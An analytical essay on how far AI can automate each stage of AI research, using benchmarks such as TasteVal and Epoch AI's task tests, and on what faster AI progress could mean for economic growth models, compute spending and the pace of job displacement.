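Forecasts of full automation assume that AI will take over every part of research, including the work that companies still leave to people. Research has roughly five stages: choosing a question, designing an experiment, carrying it out, judging the result, and taking responsibility if the result is wrong. In 2024, AI researchers interviewed for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They were right, although AI has since made progress on both.

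### Carrying out experiments

AI now does most of this stage at the leading companies. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make the same code, which trains a small AI model, run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Real training runs would speed up far less, because the speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains.

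Claude can also work from vague instructions. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers with very little explanation. In about two hours, Claude found the debugging setting that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another Claude model graded the answers, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

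People still set the goals and help when an agent gets stuck, which happens often on OpenAI's longer tasks.

### Designing experiments

On problems with a clear score, AI has recently caught up with skilled people at deciding which experiments to run. In one Anthropic project, a group of Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model performed only as well as the weak one, and 100% meant it performed as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

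The agents worked about ten times as many hours as the two people, and their result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized commercial models. People had also chosen the problem and how to score it.

*TasteVal* is a fairer comparison because people and models worked under the same limits. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the standard for that task.

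Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours of computing to match what the best expert achieved in 40, a 2.3-fold lead. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is much more certain that the model leads than by how much. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The efficiency of the best models, or how quickly they reach a good result, has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has not improved any faster, doubling every 14.6 months over the whole period.

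TasteVal's tasks also have quick and reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' level to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The experts also never tried the tasks with the scoring method hidden, so they might have done worse too.

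Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was missing from the research literature. Most submissions adjusted or combined known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% adjusted one, and 8% changed part of one. The tasks may not have needed invention, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little for it. Either way, TasteVal can't show whether people are still better at inventing methods.

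### Judging results and next steps

The strongest experts in TasteVal began by repeating an experiment to see how much the score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. The same mistake can lead a self-improving system to keep useless rewrites.

Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which can save researchers from having to run them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, using each run's earlier results. They compared the models' error with the error from guessing that each score will equal the previous one, and with the lowest error that random variation allows. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two, and at the present rate they would close 90% of it around 2030.

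Researchers also have to decide what to do after a confusing result. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in early 2026 when a researcher took a wrong turn while investigating an open-ended problem. It showed several models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the AI or the person had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the person 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

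Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had chosen badly, so the 64% does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In another 127 moments where the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If every decision resembled those in one of these two sets, people would have to choose badly over two-thirds of the time for the AI to win more than half the time.

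The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models faced the same situations. A model with this ability could already give researchers a useful second opinion, if they can tell when its suggestion is better.

### Choosing the question

In all these tests, a person had already chosen the problem. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing that choice in *TASTE*. They showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checked how often each model preferred the same proposal as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for random guessing. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. The test also measures agreement with experts rather than which project would have succeeded, so a model that judged proposals better than the experts would lose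 points wherever it disagreed with them.

In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes finding a similar weakness when he let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. The search led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude noticed that similar calculations occur in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. The connections it found were often correct but of little scientific interest until experts in those fields steered the work toward questions they cared about.

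Many scientists now use AI when choosing research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. When exploring possible directions, scientists often asked the AI what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. So people still make the final choice, but AI influences which options they consider.

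Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research greatly even if it never learns to choose good questions. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI did this work, people could spend most of their time setting directions for much more of it. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker one for self-sustaining acceleration. If only people can choose the questions, the rate at which they do so will eventually limit the pace of research, though Anthropic's staff already have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

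### Answering for the result

People still have to judge whether a result is sound before anyone builds on it. At Google DeepMind, people steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every change to the company's code before it goes in. The company calculates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai website. It would have missed the rest, so human review remains necessary even though it slows the work down.

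Scientists also check much of what AI gives them. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its answers after about a third of their requests, and more often when the work took more expertise. They may check many of the other answers without telling ChatGPT, so they probably check more than a third.

People may remain responsible for research even as AI improves, because responsibility is partly a social and legal matter. Scientific journals generally refuse to list an AI as an author, since it can't be held accountable for a paper. But human responsibility can become a formality. If AI produces a hundred results a day and a careful check takes an hour, someone who works eight hours can check only eight and has to trust the other 92.

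### Tests of whole jobs

A real job combines these stages, and often nobody has written down what a good result would look like. Epoch AI tested six leading models on this kind of work by giving them 11 of its own tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

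In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested how well AI models could do Epoch AI's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average score of 65%. The models were strongest at coding and data analysis and weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In February, when Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to automate his own work, AI had failed every task.

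Those weaknesses are surprising because AI designed experiments better than experts did in TasteVal. A likely reason for the difference is that TasteVal supplies the question and a score after every attempt, while Epoch AI's tasks require the model to work out which experiment would be informative.

A score of 65% also doesn't mean that AI can take over 65% of the work. If a report has the right data but the wrong conclusion, finding the mistake can take someone as long as redoing the analysis. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Even the two in the title, which have the highest scores on the broad Epoch Capabilities Index, can't yet do this job unaided.

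In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached the intern goal, and it kept the 2028 target (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (company statement, quoted in Ammon News, 2026).

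By this definition, the intern mainly covers the stage where AI was already strongest. A full researcher would also have to choose questions and judge whether the answers matter. OpenAI has defined the intern, but Altman's phrase for the next step is so vague that people could disagree in 2028 about whether the company has reached it.

### Scientists outside AI companies

Most scientists report much smaller gains from AI than the staff of AI companies do. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 40 hours a week can therefore do what would otherwise take about 47, a gain of about 18%. Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, a gain of 300%.

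Researchers spend some of their time checking the AI's work (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). Nearly half of the scientists in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that AI speeds up computational work and moves the bottleneck to physical experiments and validation. For example, a biologist who can generate ten times as many hypotheses still has to wait for cells to grow before testing them.

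Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) finds a similar pattern in 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and little for generating ideas and collecting data, the two tasks that researchers in an accompanying survey considered most important. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gives more of the figures.

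The study also uses an economic model to estimate how AI could affect research output. In statistics and computer science, output would roughly double with AI's present abilities, and would rise up to 15- or 16-fold if AI automated every stage that isn't physical. In the model, this gap comes from the non-physical tasks that people still do. The researchers present both figures as scenarios that depend on their assumptions.

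A randomised trial gives better evidence than asking scientists how much time they save. In March 2026, Anthropic began a trial with social scientists who did not yet use coding agents, and gave 400 of them two months of free access to Claude Code. Over the following six months, this group began 14% more empirical projects than researchers without the free access, but did not submit or post more papers, according to Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026).

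Social science papers often take longer than six months, so more papers may still appear. The extra projects may also be held up at the stages that AI speeds up least. The trial probably understates the effect of using an agent, because access changed many people's habits only slightly. For example, 34% of those with access used AI for data cleaning, compared with 25% of the control group.

Researchers who had started using coding agents on their own initiative produced more research than non-users, and an automated grader rated their work higher. But early adopters may have been more productive to begin with, so without the trial, this comparison could have led people to credit AI with the whole difference.

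### The range and quality of research

In *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that scientists who use AI tools have more impact, but the range of topics that science covers shrinks. Their research predates today's agents, and ambitious scientists may be more likely both to adopt AI and to choose popular topics. Still, a plausible cause is that AI works best where there is plenty of data, so it draws people toward well-studied subjects.

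The scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey also reported a shift toward safer questions. This could get worse as more of them ask AI what to investigate, because thousands of people consulting the same few models may get similar suggestions. But the scientists also said that AI gives them more insights from other fields.

There is less evidence on quality. Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science* cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers worldwide used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) predicts a large increase in AI-generated ideas and calls for new ways to validate them and to keep peer review working. If reviewers fall behind, poor papers could pass review more easily and good ones could wait longer for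 attention, even if the average paper is no worse.

### The value of the last human task

A simple example can show whether partial automation makes researchers more or less valuable. Suppose a company has 100 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. Each project takes 100 hours of work, with 80 spent on coding and experiments and 20 on choosing the question and judging the result. AI first takes over the coding and experiments, and later the choosing and judging too.

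| | Human hours per project | Projects per researcher each year | Researchers needed for 2,000 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| People only choose and judge | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| AI does everything | 0 | no limit from human time | 0 |

If each project is worth $20,000, a researcher's yearly output rises from $400,000 to $2 million when AI takes over the coding and experiments, minus the cost of running the AI. An hour of human judgement is then worth much more because judgement is the scarce input. If AI later learns to judge equally well for $5 an hour, no company would pay a person much more than that for the same work, even though the projects are as valuable as ever. A researcher's pay could therefore keep rising until shortly before it collapses, so high pay for research judgement does not show that it will stay scarce.

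The gain in the middle stage also depends on whether the company can run more projects. If it has only enough chips for 2,000 a year, it needs 20 researchers instead of 100. Each project still needs good judgement, but 100 people now compete for 20 jobs. Those with rare ability might earn much more, while most of the others lose their jobs. With enough chips and good questions, all 100 could stay and complete 10,000 projects a year.

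AI will probably take over judgement gradually. A company might let AI decide about small experiments and keep people for the expensive ones. If a wrong choice wastes a $1 million training run, and a person is right two percentage points more often than AI, the person's advice is worth $20,000 on average.

The work left to humans also affects whether AI progress can sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate in *TasteVal* that, if frontier research resembled their tasks, each point a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index could make experiment compute go about 15% further through better choice of experiments. In a company that spends nothing on human researchers, this would make progress self-sustaining under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only under the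 more favourable half of those assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation, but it suggests that automating the last third of research could affect the pace more than automating the middle third.

### How new researchers learn

Research taste usually develops through years of simpler work. Junior researchers clean data, repair code and reproduce other people's results, and by doing so they learn how experiments go wrong. The experts who began TasteVal by measuring random variation had probably been misled by such variation before. Companies now give much of this simpler work to AI.

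Beginners may also lose contact with experienced colleagues. One employee quoted by Anthropic says work used to depend on small favours, such as helping someone get a script running. Claude is faster, the employee says, but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration". When junior researchers ask senior colleagues for this kind of help, they often get a chance to learn how those colleagues think.

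AI could also help beginners learn faster. A student whose agents run ten experiments in the time one used to take can compare ten times as many results with what they expected. This works only if the student makes the predictions and examines the failures instead of accepting the agent's summary. In the 2025 survey cited by Issues in Science and Technology, only 27% of researchers felt they had adequate training in AI tools.

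Companies have little reason to train the new researchers that the whole field needs. Training a beginner costs more than using an AI agent, and the beginner may later leave for a competitor. A company that expects to automate research within two years has even less reason to invest in people who will need five years to become good at it.

Enrolment in computer science at American universities has also fallen. AI may be one cause, because students may expect it to take the entry-level coding jobs they would have applied for.

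The timing fits, but enrolment figures can't show why students chose another subject. Technology companies had already cut back hiring after the pandemic boom, before coding agents could do much. American graduate programmes in computing also depend heavily on foreign students, so visa restrictions may have reduced enrolment there. Some students may have moved to newer degrees in AI or data science that the statistics count separately.

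The drop in student numbers will take years to affect research, because a student who starts in 2026 will graduate around 2030 and finish a doctorate several years later. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the drop will make little difference to AI research. If full automation takes until 2040, Erdil's median date, companies will need experienced researchers throughout the 2030s and will have fewer to choose from.

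## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

AI research employs a tiny part of the workforce, so automating it would add little to economic output by itself. Economic growth would speed up only if the resulting AI systems did much more of the other work that people pay for.

The history of computers is a reason for caution about expecting AI to speed up economic growth. A desktop machine today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but average income in the United States has kept growing by about 2% a year, much as it has since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes this comparison from an article by Charles Jones and argues that AI's effect on growth will also stay modest for at least a decade or two. The blog's author is managing editor of the journal that published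 Jones's article.

### Narrow and broad capability

In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capability, such as skill at improving algorithms, feeds back into AI research, while broad capability raises economic output. AI research can therefore accelerate even if broad capability does not.

For broad capability to accelerate too, the pace of algorithmic progress must rise faster than each advance's effect on broad capability falls. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles once in the first year, twice in the second and four times in the third. If each doubling adds 4 points of broad capability in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 0.5 in the third, the yearly gains shrink from 4 points to 3 and then 2, even though algorithms improve faster each year.

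This could happen if today's methods are enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where a computer can score every attempt, but there is too little data for AI to learn practical work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration might solve old mathematical problems and produce new materials through computational chemistry, while messier fields progress slowly. The evidence from 2026 partly fits this view. AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, but the leading models still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees.

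However, the line between the two kinds of capability is not fixed. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples, or to keep learning while in use. Either method would help in almost any job.

### Growth with weak links

Even AI that can do many kinds of work may raise output slowly. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least 200 years ago. In the paper's main model, the economy combines many tasks that are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1), so the tasks that improve most slowly, which economists call weak links, limit total output.

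As machines make some goods cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on those goods and a larger share on whatever still takes human work. For example, as farming became far more productive, its share of GDP fell towards zero. This pattern, known as Baumol's cost disease, allows ordinary growth to continue even when machines do nearly everything. In one version of the model, where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, growth settles at a steady rate and labour still earns about two-thirds of all income.

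Gradually automating research raises the growth rate, because the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. But growth does not explode as long as some essential research tasks still need people.

If machines instead do every task in production, output depends on capital alone, and capital can produce more capital. Suppose a year's output equals 40% of the capital stock, the economy reinvests 20% of its output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. The stock then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better technology doubles the output from each unit of capital, the stock grows by 11% a year, and after another doubling by 27%. Growth speeds up as technology improves, but output stays finite on any given date. If machines also do all the research, Aghion and colleagues show that output can reach infinity on a definite date, as in Solomonoff's equations.

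An explosion needs less automation if tasks can more easily substitute for one another. At σ = 1, automating half of production and half of research can be enough. If research gets harder at the moderate rate *h* = 0.5 in Jones's research model, growth explodes when a 1% improvement in technology raises output by more than 0.5%. Phil Trammell later found an error in the published proof and supplied a correct one.

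Aghion and colleagues also consider a superintelligence that can do only cognitive work. Since almost all production involves some physical work, its direct effect on output might be modest. It could still cause explosive growth indirectly, by inventing much better machines for the physical tasks. But new ideas might become so hard to find that even fully automated research could not produce rapid gains.

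### The value of unlimited software

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much weak links matter. Suppose machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changed. Total output would be

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

times as large as before. The result depends heavily on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Software, 2% of GDP | Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 95% of GDP |
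|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 20 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 8,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, at which unlimited software would make the United States about 1% richer and unlimited cognitive work would make it just under a fifth richer. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. For example, computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

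These are one-time gains, because the formula leaves out any new inventions that the extra output and AI labour would make possible. Jones and Tonetti also built a model that includes them. Machines help to produce ideas, ideas improve the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. They ran it once with machines improving as they have across American private business since 1950, and once with machines improving as they have in the computer industry:

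| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 percentage points a year | 9.5 percentage points a year |
| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, at first | 1.7% | 4% |
| Economic growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income in 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

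Growth accelerates in both cases, but slowly in the first. If 3% of tasks always needed people, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. In the private-business case, though, growth over the next 75 years would look the same as it would with full automation, so decades of growth statistics might not show which future the economy was heading towards.

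The private-business case is also close to the boundary between steady and explosive growth. Under Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula, growth eventually explodes if machines take over more than about 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year, just above the historical rate of 1.7%. They estimated that rate by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". They warn in their March 2026 draft that the numbers may change.

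*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links, which economists consider a serious constraint. The speed of automation is just as important. In the past, engineers had to design a new machine or program for nearly every task. If general-purpose AI agents could take over many tasks at once, the historical rate of automation would be a poor guide to the future rate.

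### Linked feedback loops

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) arrive at a much earlier date. Their model connects research in different sectors. Better software can help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips can run more AI researchers. The model also includes an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, even if each loop is too weak by itself.

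Cunningham and colleagues apply this condition to AI, and note that the "output" in it can be the revenue of a single company. By their calibration, the core loop between AI and algorithms has a strength of 0.56, and it would need to exceed 1 to sustain acceleration alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index also lets a company spend 5% more on compute, and that compute makes up two-thirds of its research spending. The strengths then add up as follows:

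| Loop | Strength |
|---|---|
| Better AI improves algorithms | 0.56 |
| More money buys training compute | 0.05 × 6.5 = 0.33 |
| More money buys compute for research | 0.05 × 6.5 × 2/3 = 0.22 |
| Total | about 1.1 |

With these numbers, progress would accelerate even though the core loop is only about half as strong as it would need to be on its own. The total would fall below 1 if each point raised spending by less than about 4%. Nobody has measured this effect on spending well, because better models are only one reason AI companies can spend more.

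Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. This result assumes that AI does all software research, which no company has achieved. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent such a growth explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's model also allows an explosion under fast automation, so the two teams disagree more about how quickly AI will take over human work than about how growth works.

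Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* relies on mathematical work that two of Davidson's co-authors had not yet published. It gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration alone, at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, which depends most on factories and construction. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the larger economic loops are also slower.

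### Revenue, investment and compute

Part of the economic loop is already running, because better models bring in money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, and that Anthropic's has grown faster. According to Todd, Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, a pace that would multiply it 81-fold over a year. Todd doubted that this pace could last, because there were not enough chips to serve so many new customers.

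Outside investors, rather than customers, still fund most of the companies' spending, so the loop depends largely on what investors expect AI to earn later. Spending on data centres can therefore grow years before AI has much effect on the economy, but it could also fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

They have some reason to expect large returns. Todd calculated in spring 2026 that an H100, a widely used AI chip, cost about $2 an hour to rent and could do the work of about ten people with the abilities of GPT-5, a 2025 model. If AI could fully replace an American office worker who earns $50 an hour, companies would pay far more than $2 an hour for the chip.

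The world also had few AI chips relative to the amount of work people do. By Todd's estimate, all the world's AI compute could do the work of only about 100 million people with GPT-5's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI compute grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it could do the work of more than a billion such people in about two years. However, workers with GPT-5's abilities could fill few jobs without human help.

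### Running out of GDP

Spending on compute can't grow faster than the economy for long, and AI may not raise productivity fast enough to pay for ever larger investments. Basil Halperin, one of Davidson's co-authors, calls this problem "running out of GDP" in forthcoming work that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

The limit arrives quickly when spending grows as fast as AI revenue has. Suppose that compute spending starts at 1% of GDP and triples every year:

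| Compute spending as a share of GDP after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy grows 4% a year | 3% | 8% | 24% | 69% | 200% |
| Economy grows 20% a year | 2.5% | 6% | 16% | 39% | 98% |

No country could spend anything close to the later shares on chips and data centres. Even growth of 20% a year, ten times the long-run American rate of income growth, would delay the limit by less than a year.

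Compute would still grow after that, because chips get cheaper. Todd estimates that the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so a constant budget buys about 1.4 times as much each year. But the compute used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. With the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use, training compute would go from contributing about 10 points a year to progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index to just over 2, and the rest of the progress would have to come from algorithms.

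The investment loop therefore eventually requires broad capability, even though the research loop does not. Customers can increase the share of their income they spend on AI only up to a limit. After that, AI revenue can keep growing at the same rate only if AI makes the whole economy grow faster. Spending on an AI that improved only at writing training code and proving theorems would probably reach that limit early.

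Public opposition could stop the loop sooner. Local resistance led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. If progress continues to depend on more compute, even small obstacles like these would slow it.

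### Effects on firms and national output

Few firms had noticed an effect from AI by early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues, in which about nine in ten said AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8% and productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, which for productivity is less than half a percentage point a year.

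The survey is weak evidence about the newest systems, because most of the three years came before AI agents could do long tasks. Executives may also overlook small gains or fail to connect them with AI. Still, a big effect across the whole economy would have been hard for nine in ten of them to miss.

AI has had no large effect on GDP so far, which is consistent with the survey. AI companies are still small compared with the economy. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue had reached $100 billion by July, or roughly 0.3% of American GDP. If that revenue tripled every year, after three years it would equal about 9% of today's GDP, an effect that would be hard to miss in national statistics.

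Economists' forecasts for the next decade vary widely but are mostly modest. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7. Acemoglu counts gains only from tasks AI can perform, so the total depends on those tasks' share of GDP. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks worth 5% of GDP, the total gain would be 0.75%, or less than 0.1 points a year over ten years.

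According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026), Acemoglu also separates tasks whose results can be checked objectively from those that require judgement in context. This is close to the distinction between narrow and broad capability. His low estimate assumes that AI's abilities remain limited, so it is of little use for predicting what would happen if AI research accelerated and broad capability followed.

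### Early and late signs of acceleration

The price of compute could be one of the earliest public signs that AI work has become more valuable. After years of decline, it rose by 30% in the four months before Todd's analysis in spring 2026. Todd suggests new coding agents may have caused the rise, since they could do an hour of human work, which would cost $30, for about 30 cents. But a shortage of chips would also raise the price, even if AI had stopped improving.

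Revenue is another early sign, because companies can track it monthly. If it kept growing faster across the whole industry, that would be good evidence that AI was spreading into more kinds of work. But revenue could also grow quickly because AI had become very good at one valuable task, such as coding, so analysts would need to see it rise in many different industries to detect a broad acceleration.

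Spending on data centres can rise even earlier, but it mainly reflects what investors and companies expect. It can also make GDP figures misleading, because construction counts towards GDP as soon as it happens. If data-centre spending rose from 1% to 2% of GDP in a year, it could add up to a percentage point to growth before AI had made anyone more productive. The effect would be smaller in a country that imported its chips.

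Productivity statistics would probably lag well behind any acceleration in AI research. When a major new technology arrives, firms first spend time and money on retraining staff and reorganising work, which produces little measurable output. Productivity growth can therefore slow before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. The International Center for Law & Economics gives electricity and computers as earlier examples of technologies that required this kind of investment. AI research could speed up greatly during this early period without showing up in national productivity.

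A rise in productivity growth could be temporary. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with three inventions: the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only while it was spreading. Once most buildings had electric light, output per hour remained higher than it would have been without it, but the light bulb no longer added to growth. The dynamo and the microscope represent technologies with longer-lasting effects on growth.

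If the gain of just under a fifth from unlimited cognitive work led to no further inventions, it would follow the light bulb's pattern. Spread over ten years, it would raise annual growth from 2% to almost 4%, and growth would then return to 2%. For most of that decade, people could mistake the temporary rise for the start of explosive growth.

GDP could also miss some of the benefits. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the resulting estimate that users gain substantially more than AI companies earn. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more than growth. If AI helped researchers cure a common disease, people might gain years of healthy life that GDP barely records.

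## Effects of the pace on jobs, firms and states

Some effects of AI depend on how quickly it improves as well as on what it can eventually do. If AI came to do a third of all work over 40 years, many of the workers affected would retire before they needed a new job, whereas over four years most of them would be looking for one at the same time. The pace also affects how far one company or country can get ahead of another, and whether laws and safety tests can keep up.

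### A queue for new jobs

Suppose AI displaces 500,000 workers and training programmes have room for 100,000 people a year. If the job losses are spread evenly over ten years, 50,000 people lose their jobs each year and nobody has to wait for a training place. If the losses all happen within two years, 300,000 people are still waiting at the end of the second year, and the last of them will wait three more years.

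Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, builds a model of such a queue. AI eventually takes over the same amount of work in every case, and only the speed changes. If *U* displaced workers are looking for work or retraining, the number who succeed each year is

M = Z(1 − e^(−ρU/Z)),

where *Z* is the capacity of the retraining system and ρ is the rate at which people would succeed if there were no queue. With a short queue, *M* is close to ρ*U*, so people get through at the normal rate. With a long one, *M* can't rise above *Z* however many people are waiting.

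A long wait for a new job makes early retirement or disability benefits more attractive. The workers who do find jobs also enter other industries at around the same time, which temporarily lowers wages there and makes waiting less worthwhile.

| | Slower adoption | Faster adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Time to go from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Workers displaced per year at the peak | 2.6% of the workforce | almost 9% |
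| Displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8% | 26% |

Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. In the model, these earlier benefits make up for the extra losses if AI eventually raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%, or by 12.0% if the time of people who stop working is given no value. A fast transition could therefore benefit society overall and still push three times as many displaced workers out of the labour force.

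Each additional worker displaced at the peak costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, because they have to wait longer. For a worker displaced five years later, the figure is 0.46 years. The company that replaces the worker pays none of this, so it may automate sooner than would be best for everyone.

The 26% depends on the assumed capacity, *Z*. Levy Yeyati set it equal to the peak number of workers displaced on the slower path, but governments could raise it by expanding training if they expected large job losses.

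There is also evidence that faster change isn't always worse for workers. *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts* (Grigsby and Zorzi, 2026) models the shift away from fossil fuels and finds that finishing it ten years earlier reduces workers' average losses but makes the worst losses a fifth larger. A slower decline may raise average losses because more people stay in the shrinking industry until they are too old to start again easily. Levy Yeyati's model can't capture this effect because it doesn't follow individual workers as they age.

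### The comparison with Chinese imports

The usual precedent for a rapid loss of jobs is the "China shock", in which competition from Chinese imports eliminated one to two million American jobs, mostly in the 2000s. By comparison, roughly 30 million American jobs end through layoffs and closures every year. In many factory towns, the workers who lost their jobs to the China shock stayed and eventually stopped looking for work, instead of moving to growing regions and industries as economists had expected.

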